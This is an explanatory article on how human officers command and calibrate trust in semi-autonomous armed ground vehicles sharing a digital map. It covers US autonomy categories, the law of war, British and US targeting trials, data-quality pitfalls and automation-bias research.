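# Trust and command authority between human officers and autonomous combat units that share an operational picture

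## Officers, uncrewed armoured vehicles and the shared picture

An autonomous combat unit is an armed ground vehicle without a crew. Its software drives it, runs its sensors and proposes targets, and in some designs could select a target and fire without further human input. Armies want such vehicles mainly so that a machine meets the enemy before a soldier does. Officers direct them through a digital map on which soldiers and vehicles post what they find. An officer must decide how far to rely on a vehicle's reports and how much to let it do without further permission. In late 2026 a human normally approves each engagement, so nearly all practical experience is with vehicles that need this approval. Many plans would loosen this requirement, and press coverage often confuses them with current practice.

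In a hypothetical operation, a captain commands a company from an armoured control vehicle behind a ridge. Two operators sit beside her, each a soldier who watches over one armed autonomous unit. The two units have driven a kilometre ahead, towards a village. A human unit, an infantry platoon under a lieutenant, waits in a wood to the east. The captain, the operators, the lieutenant and the battalion headquarters all look at the same map, the shared picture. It shows friendly forces, known and suspected enemy positions, the village and the civilians who probably remain in it, and a boundary around a clinic into which nobody may fire.

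The camera on the lead unit picks up a vehicle beside a barn at the edge of the village. The software classifies it, with some uncertainty, as an enemy troop carrier and adds it to the map as a track, which records an object's position, the time of the last report, its identity and a measure of uncertainty. It also marks the track as a proposed target, meaning no human has yet approved an attack on it. Then the unit halts. An operator sees an image, and the captain has to decide whether to fire, look longer or leave the vehicle alone. It might be a troop carrier or a tractor under a tarpaulin, and in either case somebody may be in the barn.

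The scene is invented, but the US Army has tried out most of its parts. In July 2024, a cavalry platoon ran four robotic combat vehicles from two crewed control vehicles, according to *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024), an article from DVIDS, the US military's news service. Two control vehicles proved too few, and by September the platoon was using three. Soldiers controlled the robots remotely, and using three crewed vehicles to run four robots does little to reduce the number of soldiers needed.

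An Army Research Laboratory study of 30 September 2026, which Military Times describes, came closer to the captain's situation. Thirteen soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation with one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared set of small drones, against a human-controlled opposing force. The researchers found that the formation adapted quickly and that the soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed level as the missions grew more complex. Those ratings are useful, but a soldier can feel comfortable while approving bad targets, and a simulation includes only the difficulties its builders put into it.

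### Command, control and the map

The difference between command and control starts to matter once software does some of the work. Command is the captain's legal authority over her company and her responsibility for what it does, including the two uncrewed units. Control is the direction of particular activities, which she can delegate while keeping command. Software may control a unit's steering while an operator controls its camera, and she may give the lieutenant control of both units for an hour to cover his advance.

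In mission command, a style familiar in most NATO armies, a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. For example, a captain might tell a lieutenant to keep the enemy off the village road until dark and to stay out of the village. If the enemy appears on a farm track instead, the lieutenant moves to block it because he knows why the captain wanted the road closed.

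Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, a retired US Army colonel and a retired command sergeant major, would like to extend this to machines. In the analysis that Military Times summarises, soldiers first operate single systems, then supervise several, then coordinate mixed teams, and eventually command autonomous formations through mission command. They argue that a brigade cannot field many vehicles if each one occupies a soldier all day. That is a good reason to let units find their own way across a field, but it gives less support to comparing them with a lieutenant. An officer can delegate authority to a unit by specifying what it may do without further permission, within limits of place, time, type of target and conditions. Those limits cover the cases that somebody foresaw, which may not include the farm track.

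Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. They bind the captain no matter what she delegates. They cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter than the law. For example, they may forbid fire within a set distance of the clinic, or require positive identification, which is a set degree of certainty that an object is a lawful target.

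Doctrine calls the shared picture the common operational picture, a single display of relevant information that several headquarters use at once. Position trackers have long fed friendly locations into it automatically. An armed unit also adds its software's classifications of other people as enemies, which are more contentious. If the software misclassifies the tractor, the mistake reaches the lieutenant's screen and the battalion's within seconds, and it can look much like a scout's sighting. An officer who sees it there may take it for independent confirmation of what the operator is looking at. Much therefore depends on what each report contains, which is set by message standards.

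Maps that both soldiers and machines update are partly working equipment and partly research. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* (2026) describes Project Sandhills 2.0, an August 2026 test at Fort Bragg that put drones, semi-autonomous vehicles and counter-drone defences under one command-and-control architecture. In the same month, the Army Research Laboratory demonstrated software that lets soldiers direct air and ground robots in ordinary language and share information with them through real-time maps. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*, some of that research still has to mature with outside partners before soldiers can use it.

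### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of the law of war govern what the captain may do about the barn. The standard text of these rules is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine is a party to the Protocol, and although the United States is not, it accepts the core of all three rules as binding but disputes some of the Protocol's detail.

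The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object such as the barn is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A troop carrier in enemy use easily qualifies, but a tractor normally does not. A barn may qualify while soldiers are in it and lose that status the next day, after they have left.

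Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Compliance depends on what the captain knew or should have known beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. Harming fewer civilians than expected does not excuse a reckless shot. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

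The rules on precautions in attack require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. For the captain, "feasible" might mean moving the second unit two hundred metres to see behind the barn. One of the better arguments for using machines is that they can often wait and look when a soldier in the same danger would have to shoot.

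Software is better suited to some of these rules than others. An image classifier is directly relevant to distinction, at least for objects as recognisable as a troop carrier. But proportionality depends on how much the attack is worth to the captain's plan, which the camera image doesn't show.

### What the human does in the three US categories

US policy classifies weapons by the human's role in target selection, the step that determines which individual target or specific group of targets the weapon will attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines the categories and sets out the duties of those who build, approve and use such weapons.

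A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that its operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritise selected targets, guide the munition and even time the shot, provided the operator decides which target to attack. The captain's two units are semi-autonomous by this definition, because the software proposed the vehicle by the barn and then the unit stopped.

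An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Because the unit fires unless the captain intervenes, her silence has the effect of consent, even if she is silent only because she is reading a message from battalion.

Activation is the last human act that an unsupervised autonomous weapon requires. The captain decides where, when and within what limits to activate it, and the machine then selects targets and fires. The Department of Defense treats supervised weapons of this kind as a subset of autonomous weapons, because they can select and engage targets without further operator input even though an operator can stop them.

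Academic writers prefer the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that these match the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories fairly well. The same article shows that hardware alone doesn't determine a system's category. Anduril, a US arms company, markets its Altius drone as a system with an operator on the loop, able to fly the whole mission by itself. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. The drone could therefore be autonomous but is operated as a semi-autonomous system, by design and by standing procedure. Autonomy doesn't require recent AI either. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator choosing the targets since the early 1990s, and arguably meets the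 definition of an autonomous weapon.

The hard cases depend on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as one, but not a particular model of tank. So if the captain orders her units to attack the three carriers beside the barn, she has selected the targets, but if she orders them to attack any carrier they find in the next grid square, she has only named a class, and the machines select the targets.

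Just Security describes an awkward case that falls between the two. A brigade sends a drone swarm against one tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear from the text whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one based on the original human choice. Ground vehicles are slower than drones, so the captain's choice would often have more time to become outdated before they arrived.

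The directive's wording may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in September, and no public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

These categories do not depend on whether a vehicle drives itself. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed vehicles from the directive, even if they steer themselves, so a driverless truck that delivers ammunition across thirty kilometres of forest is not an autonomous weapon of any kind. A vehicle with a turret that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if a soldier does all the steering.

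Driving is also the more mature technology. RACER, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2021, produced a package of algorithms, data and neural networks for off-road movement. DARPA claims that the package works on any vehicle with suitable sensors, without GPS or a pre-mapped route. When a headline describes an armed vehicle as autonomous, the autonomous part is often the driving.

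### What exists in late 2026

The fullest public demonstration of the two together took place on 15 October 2026 at Fort Knox, Kentucky, where four RACER vehicles, three of them carrying a drone, searched for targets as a team. After a simulated tip from satellite imagery, an operator gave the vehicles their mission. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the Army's account, reports that the lead vehicle went up a track alone while the other three waited behind. Halfway up a hill, its software detected a possible target, and the vehicle stopped to await orders. Two others moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away, and the last vehicle came forward as the leader crested the hill.

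Movement, detection and tracking ran without human steering, but firing required a human order. As DARPA's technical adviser Jason Gregory said, "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." The remark also appears in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. In the directive's terms, the vehicles worked as semi-autonomous weapons. A person received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen. A cropped image is quick to read but leaves out the surroundings, which in the captain's case include the barn.

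The Army called the trial the first full test of the system from satellite image to ground. It was also a demonstration for about two dozen military and government visitors, with a simulated threat and a simulated rocket. Tom's Hardware reports no figures for false detections or for how long the operator took to approve. The trial shows that the sequence can work once, on a range. Tom's Hardware says European allies wanted it, while OKDiario says the US military's own European Command did. DARPA planned a further trial with serving soldiers in December, which should provide more evidence about the people involved. No results had appeared by early December.

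Ukraine has the combat experience, but its ground vehicles have much less autonomy. Rowland and Hester note in the analysis covered by Military Times that soldiers still operate most of these vehicles remotely or give them only limited autonomy. They emphasize supply runs and the evacuation of wounded, but the vehicles also have fighting roles. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026) describes a December 2024 attack in which Ukrainian forces used dozens of ground vehicles and small piloted drones against Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region. Some vehicles cleared mines and others fired machine guns, all under human operators.

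By September 2026, in Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's offensive around Lyman, the list of missions had grown to include breaching obstacles, electronic warfare, deception and guarding flanks. Heavy bomber drones carried ground vehicles to the flanks and rear of Russian positions. President Zelenskyy had ordered 50,000 ground vehicles for the army in April. Ryan draws much of this from material that the Ukrainian 3rd Corps released about its own success, so his account may overstate how well the operation went. None of the missions he lists requires a vehicle to select its own targets.

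The stronger claims of autonomy in that war concern flying weapons. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U, a munition that circles until it finds a target, can choose and strike targets without an operator. Just Security interprets current US policy as authorising no fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary. The Pentagon has not explicitly confirmed this.

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply robotic systems for all the services. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that each cover a region or a function, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous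 Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and a first operating capability by 1 October 2027.

Sources disagree on whether Congress must authorise a new combatant command. Vincent writes that it must. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although the commander needs Senate confirmation and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The second view looks better supported because it cites the statute and a precedent, Space Command in 2019. The Senate Armed Services Committee has put a similar command into its defence bill, which the full Congress may or may not adopt.

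On 1 October, a day after Hegseth's speech, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which is to bring autonomous systems into armour, artillery, aviation, engineer and supply formations. He wants combat vehicles and other equipment in soldiers' hands by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review.

Both plans deal mostly with money, careers and procurement. Ryan (2026), writing within hours of Hegseth's speech, notes that the joint command will support the existing regional commands. The captain behind the ridge would presumably get her units through the new organisations but still take orders from the same battalion.

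## Passing targeting information between officer and unit

When the unit's camera picks up a vehicle beside a barn, the captain sees one coloured symbol on her map. The sighting passes through several programs and at least one radio link to get there, and each can add an error that the symbol doesn't show. The captain has no time to trace every sighting back to the camera, so she needs to know which errors are likely and how to spot them.

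### From the camera to the map

The unit's software first detects something, perhaps a patch of the image that is warmer than the barn wall behind it. It then classifies the patch as a troop carrier, with some chance that it is a tractor. The camera gives the vehicle's direction but not its distance, so to locate it the unit combines its own position and heading with a range, which may come from a laser or a stored map of the ground. A heading error of one degree shifts the estimated position of a target a kilometre away by about 17 metres, and any error in the unit's own position adds to that.

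The unit sends this as a report. The receiving software compares it with the tracks already on the map, then updates one of them or creates a new one. Once the map displays the track, an officer assigns it to a sensor for another look or, after approving an attack, to a weapon. *To help develop robotic combat vehicle, experts at Fort Benning run futuristic computer simulation experiment* (Fisher, 2020) describes the US Army's concept for this last step. The robot sends text and images to the commander and staff, who may choose artillery, an air strike or the robot's own gun. The map has to show the assignment too. Otherwise the lieutenant may shoot at a carrier that the artillery is already engaging, or leave one alone because he assumes that somebody else is attacking it.

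ASGARD, the British Army's digital targeting network, puts such a chain into practice. It accepts reports from "any sensor", including drones, radar and the human eye, according to Rozouvan's *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*. Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD; the British Army's path to doubling lethality* (2025) traces one sighting through the version that 4 Brigade tested in Estonia in May 2025. Software called Altra picked a target out of a drone's video and wrote a short message. Lattice, a networking program, carried the message to Sitaware, the map on which the commander decided what to attack. The target then went to a program used for legal review, estimating harm to civilians and choosing a weapon, and finally to the artillery or a strike drone.

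Staff officers used to pass on much of this information by turning their chairs and telling each other what was on their screens. The network saves that time, but it also gives colleagues fewer chances to say that a target looks odd. Calibre Defence also noticed that Lattice and Sitaware seem to overlap. Two programs that each keep a picture of the battle can both forward the same sighting, so one vehicle may appear as two.

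### What a usable report contains

The entries below are invented, but an officer would want all seven kinds of information before she relied on the symbol.

| Content | Entry for the vehicle by the barn | What the captain risks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Position and error | Grid reference, standard error of 30 m on each axis | Treating a rough area as an exact point |
| Time of observation | 10:42:15 | Firing at a place the vehicle has left |
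| Identity | Troop carrier, probably enemy | Confusing the type of vehicle with its side |
| Confidence | 70% carrier, 30% other vehicle | Reading a guess as a fact |
| Sensor | Thermal camera at 900 m | Overlooking what that sensor tends to miss |
| Original source | Lead unit, observation 117 | Mistaking a copy for a second sighting |
| Image | Close view and wide view | Missing the barn and anyone near it |

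Some of these entries are ambiguous without a shared definition. A standard error of 30 metres means that about two-thirds of errors along that axis are smaller than 30 metres. The same uncertainty corresponds to a circle with a 35-metre radius that contains the vehicle half the time, or one with a 64-metre radius that contains it nine times in ten. If one maker enters 35 in the error field and another enters 64, the two figures may describe the same accuracy.

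The image takes the longest to send. On a radio link that carries 50 kilobits a second, a one-kilobyte text report takes about a sixth of a second, while a 200-kilobyte image takes 32 seconds. If the unit sends the text first, the captain sees a probable enemy carrier half a minute before she sees any evidence for it. If the unit holds the text until the image is ready, both arrive late. *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (Douglas, 2021) describes a 2021 test in which US Army engineers drove radios around a New Jersey base under simulated jamming, partly to find out how much bandwidth each section of robotic vehicles could have.

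The captain also has to tell the unit where friendly troops are, where it may not fire and which civilian sites she knows about. Friendly positions, like enemy ones, go out of date quickly, since soldiers walking at 5 km/h cover 83 metres in a minute. Boundaries change as well. If battalion enlarges the no-fire area around the clinic while a unit is out of radio contact behind a fold in the ground, the captain's map shows the new boundary but the unit still uses the old one, and nothing on her screen shows the mismatch. She can catch it if each boundary has a version number and the unit reports which version it has loaded.

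The officer's intent is harder to send. She may want the unit to watch the village road because a lieutenant has to cross it at noon. Software can take an area to search, types of vehicle to look for and a time limit, so she or an operator has to translate her purpose into those terms.

### Vehicles from different makers on one map

An army that buys units from three companies can use a single map if the makers agree on a common message format. Each vehicle's software can then work however its maker likes, as long as its messages follow that format. ASGARD used Cursor-on-Target, an open format for sharing positions and events. Each message has fixed fields for an identifier, the type of object, the time, an expiry time, how the position was obtained, and the position itself with its horizontal and vertical error. Images, confidence and much else go into an optional part that makers can fill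 in differently.

A fixed field doesn't always contain useful information. For example, a sender that doesn't know its position error enters 9,999,999 metres by convention. A map that ignores the error field shows that report with the same symbol as one accurate to five metres.

Open interfaces apply the same idea inside the vehicle and between the vehicle and its operator. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Interoperability Profile (IOP) Overarching Profile* (2011) was the US military's first attempt at a full set of open interfaces for ground robots. It covered plugs, power, video and radios, and took its control messages from JAUS, an industry standard for uncrewed systems. Buyers chose from a range of options, so two conforming vehicles could differ in what they could exchange. The profile left limits on delay to each purchase, so a conforming vehicle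 could still deliver old reports. The office planned yearly revisions, and the details of this version are now out of date.

Recent trials suggest that equipment from different manufacturers can be combined. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* (2026) describes a vehicle from the Estonian firm Milrem that carried a weapon station and drone-detecting radar from Norway's Kongsberg. Army Technology reported that data from British-operated Gereon robots entered allied networks at brigade, division and corps level during a US-led exercise. In *Chief of the General Staff* (2026), General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said that the US Army had agreed to adopt British data standards.

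Translation between formats remains a weak point. Sitaware alone handles about 20 formats. When a program converts a detailed message into a simpler format, it has to drop whatever that format has no place for. Dropping the camera model may do little harm, but without the original source, a copied report is very hard to recognise.

### The Kenya trial and the tenfold claim

On 24 November 2026 the German company ARX Robotics announced that its Gereon, a tracked vehicle, had become the first ground robot to send data directly to ASGARD. Two Gereons had gone to Kenya with 4 Brigade for Exercise Haraka Storm. LB.ua's *ARX Robotics першою інтегрувала НРК у мережу виявлення цілей Asgard Британської армії* (2026), citing the company's press release, reports that they found targets and passed the data to the network, and that a battalion used one as a remote observation post over a supply route.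 The Gereons served as scouts, not as armed units like the captain's, but an armed unit would need the same kind of connection to send its reports.

ARX also claims that the link made the army's cycle of detecting, deciding and striking ten times faster. Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026) points out that the company did not say how it measured this, give times from before and after, or explain which tasks the AI had performed. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* puts the figure in its headline, with ARX as its only source. As reported in UA.News' *ARX Robotics integrates ground robot into British Army network*, the brigade's commander, Brigadier Tom Robinson, said that such exercises help to assess what new technology does for soldiers, but did not mention speed. The Army does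 not appear to have published its own figure for the Gereon link.

In June 2025, well over a year before the announcement, Walker (2025), in *RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2025*, gave a very similar figure for the whole network, saying that ASGARD had enabled 4 Brigade to act ten times faster and ten times further than the year before. If Walker's claim and ARX's were both literally true and covered the same cycle, the brigade would now be a hundred times faster than in 2024, which nobody asserts. ARX may have borrowed the network's figure, or it may have timed one slow step that the direct link removed, such as an operator retyping what he saw on a robot's screen.

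Elsewhere, the publicity uses the number ten to mean other things. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'* describes a tenfold increase in lethality as a goal for the next ten years. In his 2026 speech, Walker said that a corps that used to attack 24 targets a day could now attack ten times as many. The most informative British figure is a smaller, fourfold gain for which both times are stated. According to Walker's 2025 speech, a corps headquarters in a separate trial joined three programs together and cut the time to engage a single target from 16 minutes to four. This figure still comes from a general making the case for his programme.

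In Kenya a year earlier, a Gereon ground robot located an armoured vehicle and sent the data to battlegroup headquarters so that a loitering munition could hit it, according to *UGVs put to the test* in the British Army's magazine, Soldier. Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm* makes clear that the target was an imitation and that the headquarters conducted the engagement, so people decided what to do with the coordinates the robot supplied.

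An industry paper in the Bundestag lobby register (*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603050023*) claims that the combined system succeeded in all 15 missions, with the Gereon up to 12 kilometres from its operator. Even if the count is right and the missions were independent, 15 straight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The count also does not show how many false targets the robot reported.

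### Old, merged and copied reports

A faster network mainly reduces the age of reports. Suppose a carrier is driving at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, and a report of its position reaches the captain 45 seconds after the camera recorded it. (The numbers in this example and the two that follow are invented.) By then the carrier can be 375 metres from its symbol. The area to search is 750 metres of road if the carrier kept to the road, or 44 hectares if it could have gone in any direction.

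On the screen, an old track can look just like a new one, with a sharp symbol beside the barn. Better software fades the symbol or draws a circle around it that grows until the next report. Both methods fail if a relay stamps the message with the time it was forwarded, because the track then looks new. The captain should therefore check the time of observation and, just before she fires, have the unit confirm that the vehicle is still there. The clocks must also agree, because a five-second difference leaves 42 metres of the vehicle's movement unaccounted for.

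At the same speed, a carrier covers two kilometres in the four minutes that the British corps headquarters needed. A faster chain reduces that distance, but a sensor still has to keep watching a moving target. Jamming could make the problem much worse. Calibre Defence found it unclear how ASGARD would function with degraded radio links. *UK MoD overhauling digital strategy amid concerns over 'exceptionally vulnerable' networks* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a British brigadier responsible for digital strategy called the forces' data and network "exceptionally vulnerable". When a map stops receiving updates, its symbols stay on the screen, and a busy officer may not notice that they have all stopped moving.

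Merging causes a different problem, because the software may combine reports of two separate carriers into one. Suppose the second unit also reports a carrier near the barn, 60 metres from the first report, and each report has a standard error of 30 metres per axis. Both errors contribute to the difference between the reports, which therefore has a standard error of about 42 metres per axis. Two sightings of the same parked carrier would be at least 60 metres apart about 37% of the time. A common rule treats two reports as possibly the same object unless sightings of one object would be that far apart less than 5% of the time. Here the limit is 104 metres, so the software may well merge the two reports.

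Passing that test shows only that both reports could be of one carrier. If the captain knows that this enemy parks carriers 60 metres apart along lanes, and both reports lie on the lane, two carriers fit the positions about 2.7 times better than one does. Merging two reports of the same carrier reduces the error to about 21 metres per axis. But if the reports are of two vehicles, merging them puts the symbol midway between the vehicles, 30 metres from each, and draws a smaller error circle around a spot that may be empty. If one of the vehicles is a tractor, the map no longer shows it separately, and its report becomes part of a track labelled as an enemy carrier.

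The opposite mistake leaves two symbols for one carrier. The captain may then call for two strikes, or see the second symbol remain after the first strike and conclude that a carrier got away. The best check for both mistakes is a single image wide enough to show the whole area. Two vehicles in the image confirm that there are two, but if only one is visible, the second might still be behind the barn, so the other unit should look from its own angle. An operator can also ask each unit to report the position of a known landmark, such as the corner of the clinic. If one unit places the corner 50 metres too far north, its position for the carrier is probably too far north as well, and the standard error in its report is too small.

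Copied reports distort the officer's confidence. Suppose that, before any report, the captain puts the odds that a vehicle in this spot is an enemy carrier at 1 to 4, or 20%. The unit then reports a carrier. Its software reports a carrier four times as often for real carriers as for other vehicles, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, or 50%.

Battalion then receives the report, gives the track a new number and sends it back down. The captain's software counts it as a second sighting, although nobody has looked at the vehicle again. It multiplies the odds by 4 again, which makes them 4 to 1, and the map shows 80%. One more copy would raise the figure to 94%. Once the original report has arrived, a copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

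The captain may see this as a track with two sources, a rising confidence figure or two symbols close together. Keeping the original source and observation number in every relayed message lets software discard repeats. If a relay has lost them, she can ask battalion who actually saw the vehicle. The press coverage of Kenya is similar, since several outlets give the tenfold figure but all seem to rely on one announcement by ARX.

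Even two separate sightings may not be fully independent. If both units run the same classifier and look at the same tarpaulin from the same side, whatever fooled one may fool the other. The second report should then get some weight, but less than a ratio of 4. A sighting from another angle or with another kind of sensor would add more.

### One map, several understandings

People can understand a situation differently even when they share a map without any of these faults. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex machines, gave the standard definition of situation awareness in 1995. A person has it when she perceives the relevant things around her, understands what they mean and can predict what they will do next. Team members share it to the extent that they agree on what they all need to know. A common map helps most with perception, because understanding and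 prediction also depend on what each person already knows and is trying to do.

In the captain's company, everyone sees the carrier symbol beside the barn. The operator has seen the image and thinks the object might be a tractor. The lieutenant, who has seen only the symbol, is sure it is a carrier and expects the captain to destroy it before he moves. The captain wants another look and assumes the lieutenant will wait. Although all three agree on where the object is, a vague message such as "carry on" could send the lieutenant into the open. The shared map may make this more likely, because people who see the same symbol have little reason to ask each other what it means.

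Software that selects information for a headquarters adds to the difficulty. Soldier (2026) describes an exercise beneath Charing Cross station in London at which ASGARD helped an analyst reduce 1,000 images of important targets to the 20 that mattered. The staff could then work from the same 20, which is useful if the selection is good. If it omits something important, they all miss it, and nobody in the room is well placed to notice.

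Armies already have a way to check understanding without a display. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two kinds of briefing that subordinates give their commander. In a confirmation briefing, they restate the mission and its purpose in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. Madison and colleagues treat the common map separately, as a tool for following progress.

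As an example of what happens without such briefings, they cite the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq, where a US aircraft mistakenly attacked a Marine unit. The controller who cleared the attack did not know that one company had moved ahead of the others. The researchers blame reliance on radio without face-to-face briefings. The case supports their argument for briefings, but it is weak evidence about displays, because a reliable map of friendly positions might have prevented the mistake.

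An autonomous unit can give only a limited back briefing. It can send back the task as recorded in its software, including the search area, the types of vehicle it will propose as targets and the boundaries it has loaded, and the captain can compare these with what she meant. This catches a wrong grid square or an outdated boundary, but not a task that no longer serves its purpose. If the lieutenant decides to cross the road 400 metres further south, the unit's search area will still match the captain's order, so somebody has to remember why she chose that area.

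## Teaching officers when to trust the unit

Even if the report about the vehicle by the barn is recent, gives the right position and has no duplicates, the captain still has to decide how far to trust the classification. A long second look wastes time and may leave the lieutenant exposed if the unit is nearly always right about vehicles like this one. But if the unit often mistakes tractors for carriers, the second look may be the only protection for whoever is in the barn.

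### What calibrated trust means

Calibrated trust means relying on a unit as much as its reliability at a particular task, in particular conditions, warrants. A captain may be right to let a unit steer itself across a dark field but check every vehicle it reports there, because the unit can be more reliable at steering than at recognising vehicles.

People also use the word "trust" for things that don't depend on how often the unit is right. An officer may like a unit because it has a pleasant voice or once got her out of trouble. She may feel confident in a decision because the software agreed with her. Or she may approve the software's proposals only because battalion told her to use them.

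The US Army has sometimes asked for a stronger kind of trust. In a report by Breaking Defense (2021) on an exercise with robotic vehicles, an official named Wallace said that an operator needs "absolute trust" that the robot will do what he or she tells it to do at a useful distance. He was talking about whether the vehicle receives commands and carries them out, and he thought this required a secure and reliable network. Absolute trust is a sensible goal for a radio link or a brake, even if no equipment is perfectly reliable, but it would be dangerous to place the same trust in the software's classification of an object such as a tarpaulin.

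Officers' actions show how much they rely on a unit, but simple counts of those actions can mislead. Suppose a unit proposes 100 targets during an exercise and is right about 80 of them. Two captains have the same approval rate, each approving 80 proposals. The first approves 78 of the correct proposals and 2 of the wrong ones. The second approves 64 of the correct proposals and 16 of the wrong ones, or 80% of each, so her checks do nothing to separate good proposals from bad.

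Over-trust means relying on the unit more than its reliability justifies, and under-trust means relying on it less than its reliability justifies. The table lists behaviour that may be a sign of either. An override here is a human decision to proceed even though the unit has withheld fire or advised against firing.

| Behaviour | Possible over-trust | Possible under-trust | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
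| Approvals | Approving many wrong proposals | Rejecting many correct ones | The images were too poor for anyone to judge |
| Checking time | As short in fog as in sunshine | Long even in plain cases | A slow radio link delayed the image |
| Overrides | Rare, even when the unit is clearly mistaken | Frequent, even when the unit is right | The officer knew something the unit did not |
| Manual control | Leaving the software in charge after it has gone wrong | Taking over tasks the software does well | The autonomous mode was too slow |

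Instructors therefore can't learn much from these figures unless they know which proposals were correct. They can easily determine this in a simulator, but it is often impossible in combat.

### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. The captain might approve an attack on the "carrier" even though the wide image shows a hay trailer hitched to it. She might also miss a second vehicle in the image because the software didn't mark it.

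The best-known military example involves Patriot, a US air defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This training encouraged more reliance than the software's performance justified, although the operators also had very little time and the system had other faults, including poor exchange of information with other radars.

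Under-trust often begins with a failure that everybody saw. A soldier who watched a unit drive into a ditch may steer it by hand long after a software update has fixed the fault. This can be dangerous even though it leaves a human in charge, because a soldier who is busy steering can't also study the camera image. A captain who has stopped believing the unit's reports may also fire on the vehicle by the barn after the unit has correctly identified it as a tractor.

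### Random advice about whether to kill

Laboratory evidence suggests that over-trust can be severe. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to launch a missile.

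The robot agreed with the participant at random in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of which answer was right. No participant learned during the session which answers had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample got 72.1% of their first answers right. The robot's advice contained no information, but when the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and accuracy fell to 53.8%. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer, so the fall applies only to the rounds with disagreement. Accuracy over all rounds would have been about 63%, which is still a serious loss.

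The second experiment, with 423 people online, produced a larger fall in accuracy, from 65.0% to 41.3% when the robot disagreed. Accuracy could fall below chance because participants' first answers were right more often than wrong, so reversing every answer would have left them at 35%. In about two-thirds of the disagreements, participants also went against their first identification when they decided whether to kill.

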